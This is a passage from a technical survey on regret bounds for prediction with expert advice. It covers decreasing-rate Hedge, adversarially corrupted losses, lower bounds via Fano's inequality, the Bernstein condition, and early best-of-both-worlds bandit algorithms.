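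This result does not contradict the theory, because the period is so short. With 1,000 experts, the first phase of the two-phase proof lasts at least 55 rounds, even if the gap is as large as 1. All 48 quarters therefore fall in that phase, where only the worst-case bound applies, and algorithms with higher learning rates can gain by committing sooner.

### When several experts can be best

Decreasing Hedge is optimal, up to constants, for i.i.d. losses with a gap and for arbitrary losses. Bilodeau, Negrea and Roy (2020) studied the cases in between in *Relaxing the I.I.D. Assumption*. In their model, the environment may choose a different distribution of losses in every round from a fixed set, and it may react to the past. Let N₀ be the number of experts that have the smallest expected loss under at least one distribution in the set, and suppose that the expected loss of every other expert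 exceeds that of the best one by at least Δ₀ under every distribution in the set. If N₀ = 1, the same expert is best by at least Δ₀ in every round, and if N₀ = N, the losses can be arbitrary.

The best possible regret in this model is of order √(T log N₀) + log N/Δ₀. Decreasing Hedge achieves this when N₀ is 1 or N. For other values, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that its regret can be of order √(T log N) even if only two experts are ever best. With a million experts, √(log N) is about 4.5 times √(log 2), so experts that the learner ruled out long ago can still add to its regret.

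The cause is a learning rate that is too high. With a rate of g/√t, the part of their upper bound that grows with T is about √T (log N₀/g + g). The standard choice g = √(log N) makes the second term √(T log N), whatever N₀ is. A constant g reduces the growing part to order √T log N₀ but raises the part that depends on the gap to order (log N)²/Δ₀. Choosing the best g would require knowing N₀ in advance.

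Bilodeau and colleagues' own algorithm, FTRL-CARE, sets the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the entropy of the current weights. As the weights concentrate on fewer experts, the entropy and the learning rate both fall. The regret bound has the optimal order for every N₀ ≥ 2, but when only one expert can be best, it is of order (log N)^(3/2)/Δ₀ instead of log N/Δ₀. Meta-CARE, a further algorithm of theirs, removes the extra factor by combining FTRL-CARE with Decreasing Hedge, and achieves the optimal order for every N₀ without knowing N₀ or Δ₀.

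## The cost of corruption, and the lower bounds

Hedge with a decreasing learning rate has bounded regret when one expert leads all the others by Δ in expectation. An adversary who alters some of the losses can make the learner take longer to find that expert. The regret this adds depends on whether regret is measured on the altered losses or the original ones. Hedge matches a lower bound up to constant factors under both measures.

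### Losses drawn with a gap, then altered

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme introduced the model of corrupted losses for bandit problems in 2018. Amir, Attias and colleagues extended it to experts in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020). In each round, the environment draws a loss vector from a fixed distribution with a gap Δ. An adversary sees this vector and may change it, as long as every loss stays between 0 and 1. The learner chooses its weights before seeing either version, and afterwards sees only the adversary's version.

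The adversary has a budget C, and in each round it uses up an amount equal to the largest change it makes to any expert's loss. With a budget of 100, it can change losses by 1 in 100 rounds or by 0.01 in 10,000 rounds. It can base these changes on everything that has happened so far, including the current round's random losses. The learner does not know Δ, C or which rounds the adversary altered.

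Such losses satisfy the self-bounding condition with a corruption level of at most 2C. The orders of regret below use C for either quantity.

Corruption can add to a learner's regret even after it stops. Suppose two experts have a gap of 0.1, and in each of the first 100 rounds the adversary gives the better expert a loss of 1 and the worse one a loss of 0. When the corruption stops, the better expert is 100 behind and needs about 1,000 more rounds to catch up. A learner that follows the expert with the smaller total loss therefore picks the worse expert for about 1,100 rounds. Each of these rounds adds 0.1 to its regret on the original losses, for a total of about 110, close to the corruption budget of 100.

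### Hedge on corrupted losses

Amir and colleagues proved that the regret always behaves roughly like this. They studied Hedge with the learning rate η_t = √(log N/t) and measured its regret on the original losses. For every adversary with budget C, the expected pseudo-regret is of order

log N/Δ + C.

The proof is shortest for a learner that knows Δ and uses the constant rate η = Δ/2. Write R′ for the expected pseudo-regret on the original losses. The argument has three steps:

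1. On the corrupted losses, a second-order bound limits the regret of Hedge to log N/η plus η times a sum of squares. The sum adds up, over all rounds and experts, the weight on each expert times the squared difference between its loss and that of i*.
2. By the linking inequality, the sum of squares is at most the total weight off i*, whatever the adversary does. On the original losses, every unit of that weight adds at least Δ to the regret. The sum of squares is therefore at most R′/Δ in expectation.
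3. The regret on the original losses exceeds the regret on the corrupted ones by at most 2C.

Together these steps give R′ ≤ log N/η + (η/Δ)R′ + 2C. With η = Δ/2, the middle term is half of R′, and rearranging gives

R′ ≤ 4 log N/Δ + 4C.

In the running example this is 92 + 4C. The adversary's changes affect only step 3, because the inequality in step 2 holds for any losses between 0 and 1.

A decreasing learning rate adds the entropy penalty. Amir and colleagues show that, after about 64 log N/Δ² rounds, the penalty is at most a fixed fraction of the regret in the same round, plus a term that shrinks exponentially in √t. Adding up all the pieces gives

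R′ ≤ 109 log N/Δ + 2C + (15/16)R′,

so R′ is at most 1,744 log N/Δ + 32C. These constants are far from tight. In the running example with C = 0, the bound is about 40,000, compared with 342 from the two-phase proof of Mourtada and Gaïffas. It becomes smaller than the worst-case bound for this learning rate only after about 450 million rounds.

### Why online mirror descent does worse

In round t, the weights of Hedge are proportional to exp(−η_t Σ_s ℓ_s(i)). Online mirror descent, a close relative of Hedge, multiplies the previous weight of each expert i by exp(−η_s ℓ_s(i)) after round s, so its weights are proportional to exp(−Σ_s η_s ℓ_s(i)).

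Hedge and mirror descent are identical if the learning rate is constant. If the rate falls, mirror descent permanently gives losses from early rounds more influence than losses from late rounds, while Hedge always gives them equal influence.

Without corruption, the difference is small. Amir and colleagues proved that mirror descent with η_t = √(log N/t) also has bounded pseudo-regret, of order (log N/Δ) log²(log N/Δ), on i.i.d. losses with a gap Δ.

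With corruption the difference can be large. In the two-expert example above, the adversary corrupts the first 100 rounds, when the learning rate is highest. With a rate proportional to 1/√t, the corrupted losses put the better expert behind by an amount proportional to 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√100 ≈ 18.6. On the same scale, each later round t reduces this deficit by only 0.1/√t on average. The better expert catches up after about 10,600 rounds, compared with 1,100 for Hedge, and the regret on the original losses is about 1,060 instead of 110.

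In general, the recovery takes about C/Δ² rounds instead of C/Δ. Amir and colleagues proved that on this kind of example, mirror descent with η_t = α/√t, where the constant α does not depend on C or Δ, has regret that is either of order at least C/Δ or exponentially large in √C.

Their simulations are consistent with this analysis. They used two experts with losses of 0 or 1 and gaps of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.4. The adversary used its whole budget in the first rounds, giving the better expert a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 0. Mirror descent had lower regret than Hedge without corruption, but much higher regret with it. Its disadvantage under corruption grew as the gap shrank.

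Not every version of mirror descent has this weakness. One of Shibukawa and Ito's algorithms is a form of mirror descent whose corruption term, for losses with a bounded second moment, is of order √(C log(NT)/Δ), up to a factor for the size of the losses. It adapts its learning rates to the observed losses and keeps every expert's weight above a small minimum, which limits how far early losses can reduce the best expert's weight.

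### Regret on the original and on the corrupted losses

Ito's bound for the same type of Hedge has a corruption term of only order √(C log N/Δ). In the running example with C = 1,000, this term is about 152, compared with 1,000 in the bound of Amir and colleagues. Yet Amir and colleagues also showed that no algorithm can avoid a term of order C.

One lower-bound example has two experts, one with loss 0 and one with loss 1 in every round, and the learner does not know which is which. In the first C rounds, the adversary changes the loss of 1 to 0. Both experts then have the same loss, so the learner can only guess, and its expected regret on the original losses is C/2.

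On the corrupted losses, however, both experts have loss 0 in those rounds, so the learner's regret is zero. The results do not conflict, because Ito measures regret on the corrupted losses and Amir and colleagues measure it on the original ones.

Write R for the pseudo-regret on the corrupted losses and R′, as before, for that on the original losses, both against i*. The two differ by at most 2C. Ito's bound therefore implies

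R′ ≤ R + 2C, which is of order log N/Δ + √(C log N/Δ) + C.

The square root is the geometric mean of C and log N/Δ, so it is at most their average. Ito's bound therefore implies the bound of Amir and colleagues, which is of order log N/Δ + C. In the other direction, their bound implies only that R is of order log N/Δ + C, because the conversion again adds up to 2C, so Ito's bound is stronger.

The appropriate measure depends on what the adversary corrupts:

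- **The forecasts themselves.** Suppose a faulty data feed causes a forecaster to issue bad predictions. A learner that followed them really did suffer the loss, so the corrupted losses are the right measure.
- **Only the observations.** Suppose fake clicks make an advertisement look more popular than it is. The advertiser earns money only from genuine customers, so the original losses are the right measure. Amir and colleagues had this kind of application in mind, with malicious users who distort the feedback of a recommendation system.

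Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, consider a third measure, which counts only the rounds that the adversary did not corrupt. No algorithm can avoid a term of order C under this measure either. They then explain how this is consistent with the existence of algorithms whose regret is always of order √T.

The example again has one expert with loss 0 and one with loss 1. In each of the first 2C rounds, the adversary swaps the two losses with probability ½, which uses a budget of C on average. Each expert is then equally likely to have loss 0, as in the earlier example of a single fair coin, so the learner learns nothing about which expert is better, even if it knows C. On average, its loss is ½ higher than the better expert's in each round without a swap and ½ lower in each round with one. These differences cancel when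 regret is measured on the corrupted losses, so that regret can be small even though the regret on the untouched rounds is about C/2.

Ito notes that the square-root bound was the first theoretical evidence that Hedge withstands corruption better than Follow-the-Leader. An adversary with a budget of 1,000 can impose the alternating losses from the first section for 1,000 rounds. Over those rounds, Follow-the-Leader has a regret of about 500 on the corrupted losses. With ten experts, Hedge's worst-case guarantee of √(T log N) limits its regret to at most 48 over the same rounds.

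### The lower bound without corruption

Mourtada and Gaïffas proved that the rate log N/Δ is the best possible for losses between 0 and 1. Suppose that N ≥ 4, Δ < ¼ and T ≥ log N/(16Δ²). For every algorithm, there is then an i.i.d. distribution of losses with gap Δ for which

R̄_T ≥ log N/(256Δ).

The proof gives the N experts independent losses in {0, 1}. Expert i* has loss 1 with probability ½ − Δ, and every other expert has loss 1 with probability ½. The pseudo-regret is Δ times the expected total weight the learner puts on the other experts, so it is small only if the learner finds i* quickly.

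The better coin becomes detectable only after about log N/Δ² tosses. The formal argument considers the first T₀ = log N/(16Δ²) rounds, since later rounds can only add to the regret:

1. Let the learner pick one expert at random in each round, with probabilities given by its weights. This does not change the expected weight off i*. Say that the learner succeeds if it picks i* in more than half of the T₀ rounds.
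2. For comparison, suppose that all N coins are fair. The losses then contain no information about i*. Since the learner can pick at most one expert more than half the time, its probability of success, averaged over the N possible choices of i*, is at most 1/N.
3. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how well data can distinguish two distributions, and it adds up over independent rounds. Replacing one fair coin with a coin of bias Δ contributes at most 4Δ² per round, so the total over T₀ rounds is at most (log N)/4.
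4. Fano's inequality turns this limit on information into a limit on success. The average probability of success is at most ((log N)/4 + log 2)/log N, which is at most ¾ when N ≥ 4.

For at least one choice of i*, the learner therefore fails with probability at least ¼, in which case it plays worse experts in at least half the rounds. The expected weight off i* is at least T₀/8, and multiplying by Δ gives log N/(128Δ). Rounding T₀ down to a whole number of rounds reduces the bound by at most another factor of 2.

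For ten experts and Δ = 0.1, the lower bound is 0.09, while the upper bound for Hedge is 342. Calculating the divergence exactly and choosing the best number of rounds, about 40, raises the lower bound to about 0.7. The lower bound settles how the regret depends on N and Δ, but it gives little information about the size of the regret for given losses.

The coins also need to be close to fair. For unbounded losses, Shibukawa and Ito use a construction in which the best expert always has loss 0 and each of the others occasionally has a large loss. If losses cannot exceed 1, the equivalent is to give each worse expert a loss of 1 with probability Δ. A single loss then rules out an expert, so the learner can eliminate all the worse experts in about log N/Δ rounds. The regret is only of order log N, although the gap is still Δ.

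### The lower bound with corruption

When regret is measured on the corrupted losses, an adversary gains nothing by reducing the gap to zero, because tied experts cause no pseudo-regret. If the adversary leaves the gap at Δ, the learner finds the best expert after about (log N)/Δ² rounds. The adversary does the most damage by shrinking the gap to a size that the learner can detect just as the corruption budget runs out.

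Suppose that C is between log N/Δ and ΔT. In Ito's construction, the gap during the first C/Δ rounds is

Δ′ = √(Δ log N/C),

and afterwards it is Δ. With this choice, log N/Δ′² = C/Δ, so the learner needs about as many rounds to detect the smaller gap as the adversary can maintain it. The lower bound without corruption, with Δ′ in place of Δ, gives a pseudo-regret of at least

log N/(256Δ′) = √(C log N/Δ)/256.

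Later rounds cannot reduce the regret, because i* remains the best expert. The published proof omits the factor 1/256 at this step, but the omission does not affect the order of the bound.

It remains to check the budget. The gap falls short of Δ by Δ − Δ′ in each of the first C/Δ rounds, so the total shortfall is

(C/Δ)(Δ − Δ′) = C − √(C log N/Δ),

which is less than C. An adversary can produce these losses from i.i.d. ones by sometimes changing the best expert's loss from 0 to 1, just often enough to raise its mean by Δ − Δ′.

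With ten experts, Δ = 0.1 and C = 1,000, the smaller gap is about 0.015 and lasts for 10,000 rounds. Over those rounds, the gap's total shortfall from Δ is 848.

The same environment also explains the difference between the two measures of regret. The lower bound implies that any algorithm places a total weight of at least C/(256Δ) on experts other than the best one. Each unit of this weight adds Δ′ to the regret on the corrupted losses, for a total of order √(C log N/Δ), and Δ to the regret on the original losses, for a total of order C. Ito's result and that of Amir and colleagues therefore agree on how much weight the learner misplaces.

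### The best possible rate

For regret on the corrupted losses, Ito's upper and lower bounds together show that the best possible pseudo-regret over all environments with gap Δ and corruption level C is of order

min{ log N/Δ + √(C log N/Δ), √(T log N) }.

Decreasing Hedge achieves this rate without taking Δ, C or T as input. The lower bound also applies to algorithms designed for particular values of Δ and C, so tuning to these values would improve the regret by at most a constant factor.

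If T is at least log N/Δ², there are three regimes, depending on the size of C. The table gives their limits and rates for ten experts with Δ = 0.1, omitting constants.

| Corruption level | Order of the regret | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C below log N/Δ | log N/Δ | 23, for C up to 23 | 23, for C up to 23 |
| C between log N/Δ and ΔT | √(C log N/Δ) | 23 to 152, for C up to 1,000 | 23 to 1,517, for C up to 100,000 |
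| C above ΔT | √(T log N) | 152 | 1,517 |

When C is small, the learner needs about log N/Δ² rounds to find the best expert anyway, and the corruption adds at most a constant factor. When C exceeds ΔT, the adversary has enough budget to keep the gap at √(log N/T) for all T rounds, because the total shortfall from Δ is less than ΔT. A gap of this size is the hardest case for arbitrary losses.

If T is less than (log N)/Δ², the rate is √(T log N) whatever the value of C, because even without corruption the learner does not have enough time to find the best expert.

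Section 4.1 of Ito's paper, which summarises earlier work, gives the rate of decreasing Hedge as √(log N/Δ) on i.i.d. losses and √(log N/Δ) + C with corruption. The square roots are misprints. The introduction has log N/Δ in both places, and the lower bound of Mourtada and Gaïffas rules out the square-root rate when Δ is small.

Ito asked whether other problems also have regret bounds in which the corruption term grows only as √C. *Accelerated Rates between Stochastic and Adversarial Online Convex Optimization* (2023) shows that such bounds exist when the learner chooses a point in each round and suffers a convex loss there. The loss functions are i.i.d. except for an adversarial perturbation in each round, and the largest gradient norms of these perturbations sum to at most C. The regret bound on the perturbed losses is the i.i.d. rate plus a term of order √C.

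## Fast rates when the gap is small: the Bernstein condition

A single expert that performs nearly as well as the best one makes the bound log N/Δ useless, so Mourtada and Gaïffas call the gap Δ a "rather brittle measure" of difficulty. Such an expert only sometimes makes the problem harder.

In the running example, adding an eleventh expert with mean loss 0.301 reduces the gap to 0.001. Suppose first that the new expert is a near-copy of the best one. Their losses are equal in 99.9% of rounds, and in the rest the copy always has loss 1 and the best expert has loss 0. The first round in which they differ comes after 1,000 rounds on average.

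Now suppose the new expert's losses are independent of the best expert's, with the gap still 0.001. The two experts differ in 42% of rounds, and the new one does better in almost half of those. It therefore takes hundreds of thousands of rounds to tell which is better, whereas the new expert in the previous case was easy to tell from the best despite having the same gap.

### The condition

The Bernstein condition distinguishes these cases by comparing the typical size of a loss difference with its mean. Let x_t(i) = ℓ_t(i) − ℓ_t(i*) be the excess loss of expert i in round t. For an exponent β between 0 and 1 and a constant B > 0, the losses satisfy the (β, B)-Bernstein condition if, for every expert i and every round t,

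E[x_t(i)² | past] ≤ B · (E[x_t(i) | past])^β.

When β = 1, the condition requires the mean squared difference to be at most B times the mean difference. If losses are 0 or 1, the mean squared difference is the probability that the two experts have different losses. For the near-copy, the mean squared difference and the mean difference are both 0.001, so B = 1 is enough. The independent rival requires B = 420. For the other nine experts in the running example, B = 4.6 is enough if their losses are independent of the best expert's. Adding the near-copy therefore raises 1/Δ from 10 to 1,000 but leaves B at 4.6.

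A smaller β gives a weaker condition. With β = 0 and B = 1, it holds for any losses between 0 and 1, provided that i* has the smallest conditional mean in every round. Every β requires this, because a negative mean difference would make the right side meaningless, so the Bernstein condition has no counterpart to the corruption level C. Koolen, Grünwald and van Erven (2016), in *Combining Adversarial Guarantees and Stochastic Fast Rates in Online Learning*, describe the assumption of a fixed best expert as very strong for losses that are not i.i.d.

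The two conditions also differ when another expert ties with i*. If that expert is an exact copy of i*, both sides of the Bernstein inequality are zero, so it holds, whereas the self-bounding condition requires C ≥ ΔT. If the two experts have the same expected loss but their losses are not always equal, the left side is positive and the right side is zero, so the Bernstein condition fails for every β > 0.

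### Where the condition comes from

The condition comes from classification, where a learner sees n labelled examples and chooses a rule that predicts the label, 0 or 1, of new inputs. In general, the learned rule's error rate exceeds the best rule's by order 1/√n. If some rule never errs, the excess is of order 1/n. In the late 1990s, Mammen and Tsybakov began to look for conditions that give rates in between.

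Let η(x) be the probability that input x has label 1. The best rule predicts 1 when η(x) ≥ ½, and any rule that disagrees with it at x has an error probability that is |2η(x) − 1| higher there. *Risk bounds for statistical learning* (Massart and Nédélec, 2006) focuses on the assumption that |2η(x) − 1| ≥ h for every x, so no label is close to a coin toss. A rule's extra error rate is then at least h times the probability that it disagrees with the best rule. This is the Bernstein condition with β = 1 and B = 1/h.

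For example, suppose two experts predict whether each email is spam. Some senders' mail is 90% spam, and all other senders' mail is 10% spam. Expert 1 makes the better guess for every sender. Expert 2 makes the same guesses except for one sender, who sends one email in 1,000. On that sender's mail, expert 1 is wrong 10% of the time and expert 2 is wrong 90% of the time. The gap is 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008 and the experts disagree with probability 0.001, so B = 0.001/0.0008 = 1.25. If that sender sent only one email in 10,000, the gap would be ten times smaller, but B would still be 1.25.

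For rules of VC dimension V, Massart and Nédélec show that the excess error is of order √(V/n) in general. Under their condition, it is at most of order V/(nh), up to a logarithmic factor, once h exceeds √(V/n). Multiplying by n gives √(Vn) and V/h, which have the same form as √(T log N) and log N/Δ. But h measures the noise in the labels, so it need not be small when two rules are arbitrarily similar. The fast rate can also hold even when the best rule makes many errors. With h = ½, for example, it may err on a quarter of all examples.

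Tsybakov's version allows some labels to be close to coin tosses, as long as such labels are rare. If the probability that |2η(X) − 1| ≤ t is at most a constant times t^κ, then the Bernstein condition holds with β = κ/(κ + 1). *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) proved that the best possible excess error under this condition is of order (V/n)^(1/(2−β)), ignoring the dependence on the confidence level. The known upper and lower bounds had differed by a logarithmic factor for twenty years. The paper's algorithm divides the inputs into regions with roughly similar noise, then picks a rule that meets a separate error limit in each region.

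### A gap implies the condition

If every other expert's conditional mean loss exceeds that of i* by at least Δ in every round, the Bernstein condition holds with β = 1 and B = 1/Δ. The proof by Koolen and colleagues takes one line. Since losses lie between 0 and 1,

E[x_t(i)² | past] ≤ 1 = (1/Δ)·Δ ≤ (1/Δ)·E[x_t(i) | past].

The constant B = 1/Δ is often larger than necessary. For i.i.d. losses, Mourtada and Gaïffas show that B = 1 + 2μ/Δ also works, where μ is the best expert's mean loss. In their simulation where AdaHedge did better than decreasing Hedge, μ = Δ = 0.04, which gives B = 3 instead of 25. If the best expert never has a loss, B = 1 works for any gap.

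The Bernstein condition can also hold when the self-bounding condition is of no use. Koolen and colleagues consider experts that predict the next digit of a binary sequence from its last m digits, with one expert for each of the 2^(2^m) possible prediction rules. Suppose that m = 3 and that, after each pattern of three digits, the next digit is 1 with probability 0.2 or 0.8. In every round, 127 of the other 255 experts make the same prediction as the best one, so the conditional gap is always zero. The Bernstein condition still holds with β = 1 and B = 1/0.6 ≈ 1.7, because an expert that disagrees with the best one in a round has an expected loss 0.6 higher in that round.

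### The regret of second-order algorithms

Algorithms whose regret depends on the variance of the losses, or on the learner's squared excess loss, benefit from the Bernstein condition without knowing β or B. To keep B for the Bernstein constant, write b for the additive term in their guarantee, so that R ≤ √(A·X) + b, where X is the sum of variances or of squared excess losses over all rounds. For β = 1, the argument has three steps:

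1. As in the argument for a gap, the variance and the learner's squared excess loss in each round are at most Σ_i p_t(i) x_t(i)².
2. The learner fixes its weights before the losses appear. By the Bernstein condition, the expected value of this sum is at most B Σ_i p_t(i) E[x_t(i) | past], which is B times the learner's expected regret in that round.
3. Adding up the rounds gives E[X] ≤ B·R, and so R ≤ √(A·B·R) + b.

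Solving for R gives the bound for losses with a gap and C = 0, with B in place of 1/Δ:

R ≤ AB + b + √(ABb).

Because A and b are of order log N, the regret is of order B log N. In the running example, solving the quadratic exactly for AdaHedge gives a bound of 52 instead of 102. Adding the near-copy raises the bound based on the gap to about 9,600. It raises the bound based on B only to 54, and this increase comes from the eleventh expert.

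When β is below 1, step 2 gives B times the expected regret of the round raised to the power β. Since x^β is concave, the sum over rounds is largest when the regret is spread evenly, so E[X] ≤ B·T^(1−β)·R^β. Solving again gives regret of order

(B log N)^(1/(2−β)) · T^((1−β)/(2−β)),

which is √(T log N) at β = 0 with B = 1, grows like T^(1/3) at β = ½, and does not grow with T at β = 1. Mourtada and Gaïffas give the bound in this form for algorithms such as Adapt-ML-Prod, whose log log T term they leave out.

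Koolen and colleagues had proved the same rates in T for Squint, in expectation and with high probability. The high-probability version uses an equivalent property, the central condition, which limits the mean of exp(−η x_t(i)) and so limits how often a worse expert can beat the best one by a wide margin. They argue from known results in classification that the exponents cannot be improved in general. They report that Audibert showed in 2004 that Hedge can reach similar rates, but only with a learning rate tuned to the unknown β.

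Koolen and colleagues also constructed an example with infinitely many experts and no gap. The best expert always has loss ½. For k ≥ 2, expert k has loss ½ + 1/k or ½ − 1/k, with probabilities that make its mean loss ½ + 1/k², so the means come arbitrarily close to ½. Expert k's mean excess loss and mean squared excess loss are both 1/k², so the Bernstein condition still holds with β = 1 and B = 1, and Squint's regret grows only like log log T. In a variant with infinitely many experts that deviate by more than some fixed amount, Follow-the-Leader has regret proportional to T, because in any round some bad expert has been lucky in every round so far.

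The same idea applies to online convex optimisation, where the learner chooses a point and every nearby point is a near-copy of it. *MetaGrad* (2021) states the Bernstein condition for the gradients of the losses. In an example by Koolen and colleagues, the learner guesses a number between 0 and 1, and its loss is the distance between the guess and a random outcome. If the outcome's density is at least m everywhere, then β = 1 and B = 1/(2m), and regret grows like log T.

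### Why decreasing Hedge cannot use the condition

Hedge with a decreasing learning rate has regret of order log N/Δ on i.i.d. losses, but Mourtada and Gaïffas proved that a small B does not reduce this regret.

In their example, the learning rate is c₀√(log N/t), one expert has loss 0 in every round, and all the others have loss Δ = √(log N/T)/c₀, provided this is at most 1. Since Δ² ≤ Δ, the Bernstein condition holds with β = 1 and B = 1. After t rounds, the best expert's lead multiplied by the learning rate is at most √(t/T)·log N. Each of the other experts therefore always has at least 1/N of the best expert's weight, and together they hold at least a third of the total. The regret is at least ΔT/3, or

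√(T log N)/(3c₀).

For ten experts and c₀ = 2, this is 25 at T = 10,000 and 253 at T = 1,000,000. AdaHedge's regret on these losses is at most 18 for any T. The losses are not random, so Follow-the-Leader finds the best expert after one round.

The losses in this example change with T. For fixed losses with a gap, the regret of decreasing Hedge stays bounded, but a second theorem shows that the limit always depends on 1/Δ. For every i.i.d. distribution of losses with a unique best expert, if c₀ ≥ 1 and T ≥ 1/(4Δ²),

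R̄_T ≥ 1/(450 c₀⁴ (log N)² Δ).

The constant is tiny, and in the running example the bound is only 0.0003, but it holds for every such distribution. Together with the upper bound, it shows that the eventual regret is proportional to 1/Δ, up to factors of log N.

The effect can be large, as in the spam filter example. If we ignore chance variation in expert 1's lead, decreasing Hedge with c₀ = 2 has a pseudo-regret of about 240 after one million emails and about 740 in the long run. AdaHedge's is at most 9. If the unusual sender is ten times rarer, the long-run pseudo-regret of decreasing Hedge rises to about 7,400, while AdaHedge's is still at most 9.

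The cause is the learning rate. Under the Bernstein condition with β = 1, the best expert's lead over an expert with gap Δ grows like Δt, while chance variation in the lead is of order √(BΔt). The lead is therefore reliable after about B log N/Δ rounds, or about 1,100 emails here. To shift most of its weight to the best expert by then, Hedge needs a learning rate of order 1/B, or 0.8. But the decreasing rate has already fallen to 0.05, so the weights are still almost equal. Decreasing Hedge separates the experts only after order log N/Δ² rounds, or about a million.

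As Mourtada and Gaïffas explain, decreasing Hedge rules out clearly bad experts at the right time. Only the experts close to the best one need a larger learning rate, which is safe under the Bernstein condition because their losses differ little from the best expert's. AdaHedge reaches this learning rate automatically because the sum of mixability gaps that sets it stays of order B log N.

### When the condition must hold for mixtures

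In the expert problem, checking the condition for each expert separately is enough, because step 1 reduces the learner's mixture to its components. Separate checks are not enough when the experts are not always available. Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026), in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning*, study a learner that needs one prediction rule with low error on each of many overlapping groups, such as demographic groups. They run Adapt-ML-Prod with one expert for each rule-group pair, active only when the current example belongs to that group.

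The learner's mixture now changes with the groups an example belongs to. A rule that is worse than the best rule on a whole group may be better than it on part of the group, so the mixture's mean excess loss can be small even when its squared excess loss is large. Sun and colleagues therefore require the inequality for every mixture. Then the excess error on a group falls in inverse proportion to the number of examples from that group. On groups that violate the condition, the same algorithm still has the usual slow rate.

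They also prove that the stronger requirement is needed. In their counterexample, every single rule satisfies the condition with B = 6 and every group has a gap, but no learner can avoid the slow rate. Sun and colleagues call their inequality "self-bounding" too, where it means that the mean of a loss difference bounds its mean square.

### Bernstein conditions and corruption

The Bernstein condition allows small gaps but no corruption, and the self-bounding condition allows corruption but needs a gap. Work from 2024 to 2026 comes close to combining them:

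- Kato and Ito (2024), in *LC-Tsallis-INF*, study a bandit problem in which the learner sees some information before each choice and the gap depends on that information. If small gaps are rare, in Tsybakov's sense with exponent κ, regret grows like T^(1/(2+κ)) up to logarithmic factors, the same power as under the corresponding Bernstein condition. Their bound with corruption assumes a constant gap.
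- Tsuchiya and Ito (2024), in *Fast Rates in Online Convex Optimization*, allow corruption without a gap between points. If the optimum lies on a curved part of the boundary of the allowed set, the squared distance from it is at most a constant times the excess expected loss, which plays the role of the Bernstein condition. Their regret is of order ρ log T + √(Cρ log T), where ρ is the radius of a sphere that encloses the set and touches it at the optimum.
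- For experts with unbounded losses, Shibukawa and Ito still assume a smallest gap.

None of these papers covers experts that satisfy the Bernstein condition before an adversary alters their losses, but the three steps above extend to this case. Suppose the original losses are i.i.d. and satisfy the condition with β = 1, and the largest changes in each round add up to at most C. Altering a round's losses by at most c_t raises each squared difference by at most 4c_t, and the regret on the original losses exceeds the regret R on the altered ones by at most 2C. Step 3 becomes

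E[X] ≤ B(R + 2C) + 4C,

and for B ≥ 1 the regret on the altered losses is of order B log N + √(C·B·log N). In the running example with the near-copy and C = 100, the bound for AdaHedge is about 143.

This is Ito's bound with B in place of 1/Δ, and his lower bound shows that its order is optimal. The experts' losses in his construction are nearly fair coin flips with gap Δ, for which B = 1/(2Δ), so choosing Δ = 1/(2B) gives a lower bound of order √(C·B·log N) for B above 2 and C between roughly B log N and T/B. For β below 1, the same steps add a corruption term of order √(B log N · T^(1−β) · C^β), and whether an algorithm can do better is open.

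## The condition's origin in bandit problems, where regret grows with log T

Zimmert and Seldin first stated the self-bounding condition for bandit problems. Gaillard and colleagues had already used the same inequality, without corruption, for experts. The bandit version came from a search, begun in 2012, for one algorithm with the best possible regret on both random and arbitrary losses.

### Bandit feedback and its two classical rates

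In each round of a bandit problem, the learner draws one of N options with probabilities p_t and sees only that option's loss. Exp3, the standard algorithm for arbitrary losses, runs Hedge on estimated losses. It estimates the chosen option's loss as the observed loss divided by that option's probability, and every other option's loss as zero. If an option has loss ½ and probability 1%, its estimate is 50 in about one round out of a hundred and 0 in the rest, which averages to ½. But the variance of the estimate for option i grows like 1/p_t(i).

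Exp3 keeps regret to order √(NT log N) on arbitrary losses. Audibert and Bubeck removed the √(log N) factor in 2009, and the resulting √(NT) is the best possible order.

For i.i.d. losses with means near ½, the best possible order of regret is log T · Σ_i 1/Δ_i, where Δ_i is the gap between option i's mean loss and the lowest mean loss, and the sum runs over the options worse than the best. Lai and Robbins proved the lower bound in 1985. The 2002 algorithm UCB1 achieves this order by always choosing the option with the lowest plausible mean loss, given the losses observed from it so far.

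In the running example, the inverse gaps add up to 55. At T = 1,000,000, log T · Σ_i 1/Δ_i is about 760 and √(NT) is about 3,160, ignoring constants. The corresponding values with expert advice are 23 and 1,517.

The factor log T arises because the learner must keep trying options that look bad. Suppose it tries two options n times each, then permanently drops the one that looks worse. If the gap between them is Δ, it drops the better option with probability up to about exp(−nΔ²/2). That mistake adds Δ to the regret in every later round, or about ΔT in total, and the learner never discovers it. To make the mistake rarer than 1 in T, the learner needs n ≈ 2 log T/Δ² trials of each option. Each trial of the worse option adds Δ to the regret, so the total regret is about 2 log T/Δ.

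With expert advice, a wrong judgement corrects itself at no cost in extra trials, so regret can stop growing.

### Testing for randomness

Bubeck and Slivkins (2012), in *The best of both worlds*, pointed out that UCB1 can have regret proportional to T on arbitrary losses, while the original Exp3, which mixes in uniform exploration, has regret of order at least √T even on i.i.d. losses. They gave a single algorithm, SAO ("Stochastic and Adversarial Optimal"), that achieves log T regret on i.i.d. losses and √T regret on arbitrary losses, up to logarithmic factors.

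SAO assumes that the losses are random until it sees evidence against this. A simplified version for two options has three phases:

1. **Exploration.** The learner picks each option with probability ½ until their estimated average losses differ by more than a threshold of order log T/√t. If the gap is Δ, this takes a number of rounds τ of order (log T)²/Δ².
2. **Exploitation.** The learner mostly picks the better option, and picks the other with probability τ/(2t). After every round it checks that the estimated gap is still between a third and five thirds of the threshold that ended the first phase. It also checks, for each option, that the average of the weighted estimates is close to the plain average of the observed losses.
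3. **Defence.** If a check fails, the learner switches permanently to a version of Exp3.

The checks have to be loose enough for random losses to pass them, even though the learner rarely observes the second option, and strict enough that an adversary who passes them cannot do much damage. Bubeck and Slivkins called it surprising that checks can do both.

Their regret bounds exceed the classical rates by powers of log T and log N, and they described SAO as "no more (and no less) than a theoretical proof of concept". They suggested that future work cover losses that are random most of the time but adversarial in a few short intervals. SAO treats such losses as adversarial, because a single failed check ends the exploitation phase.

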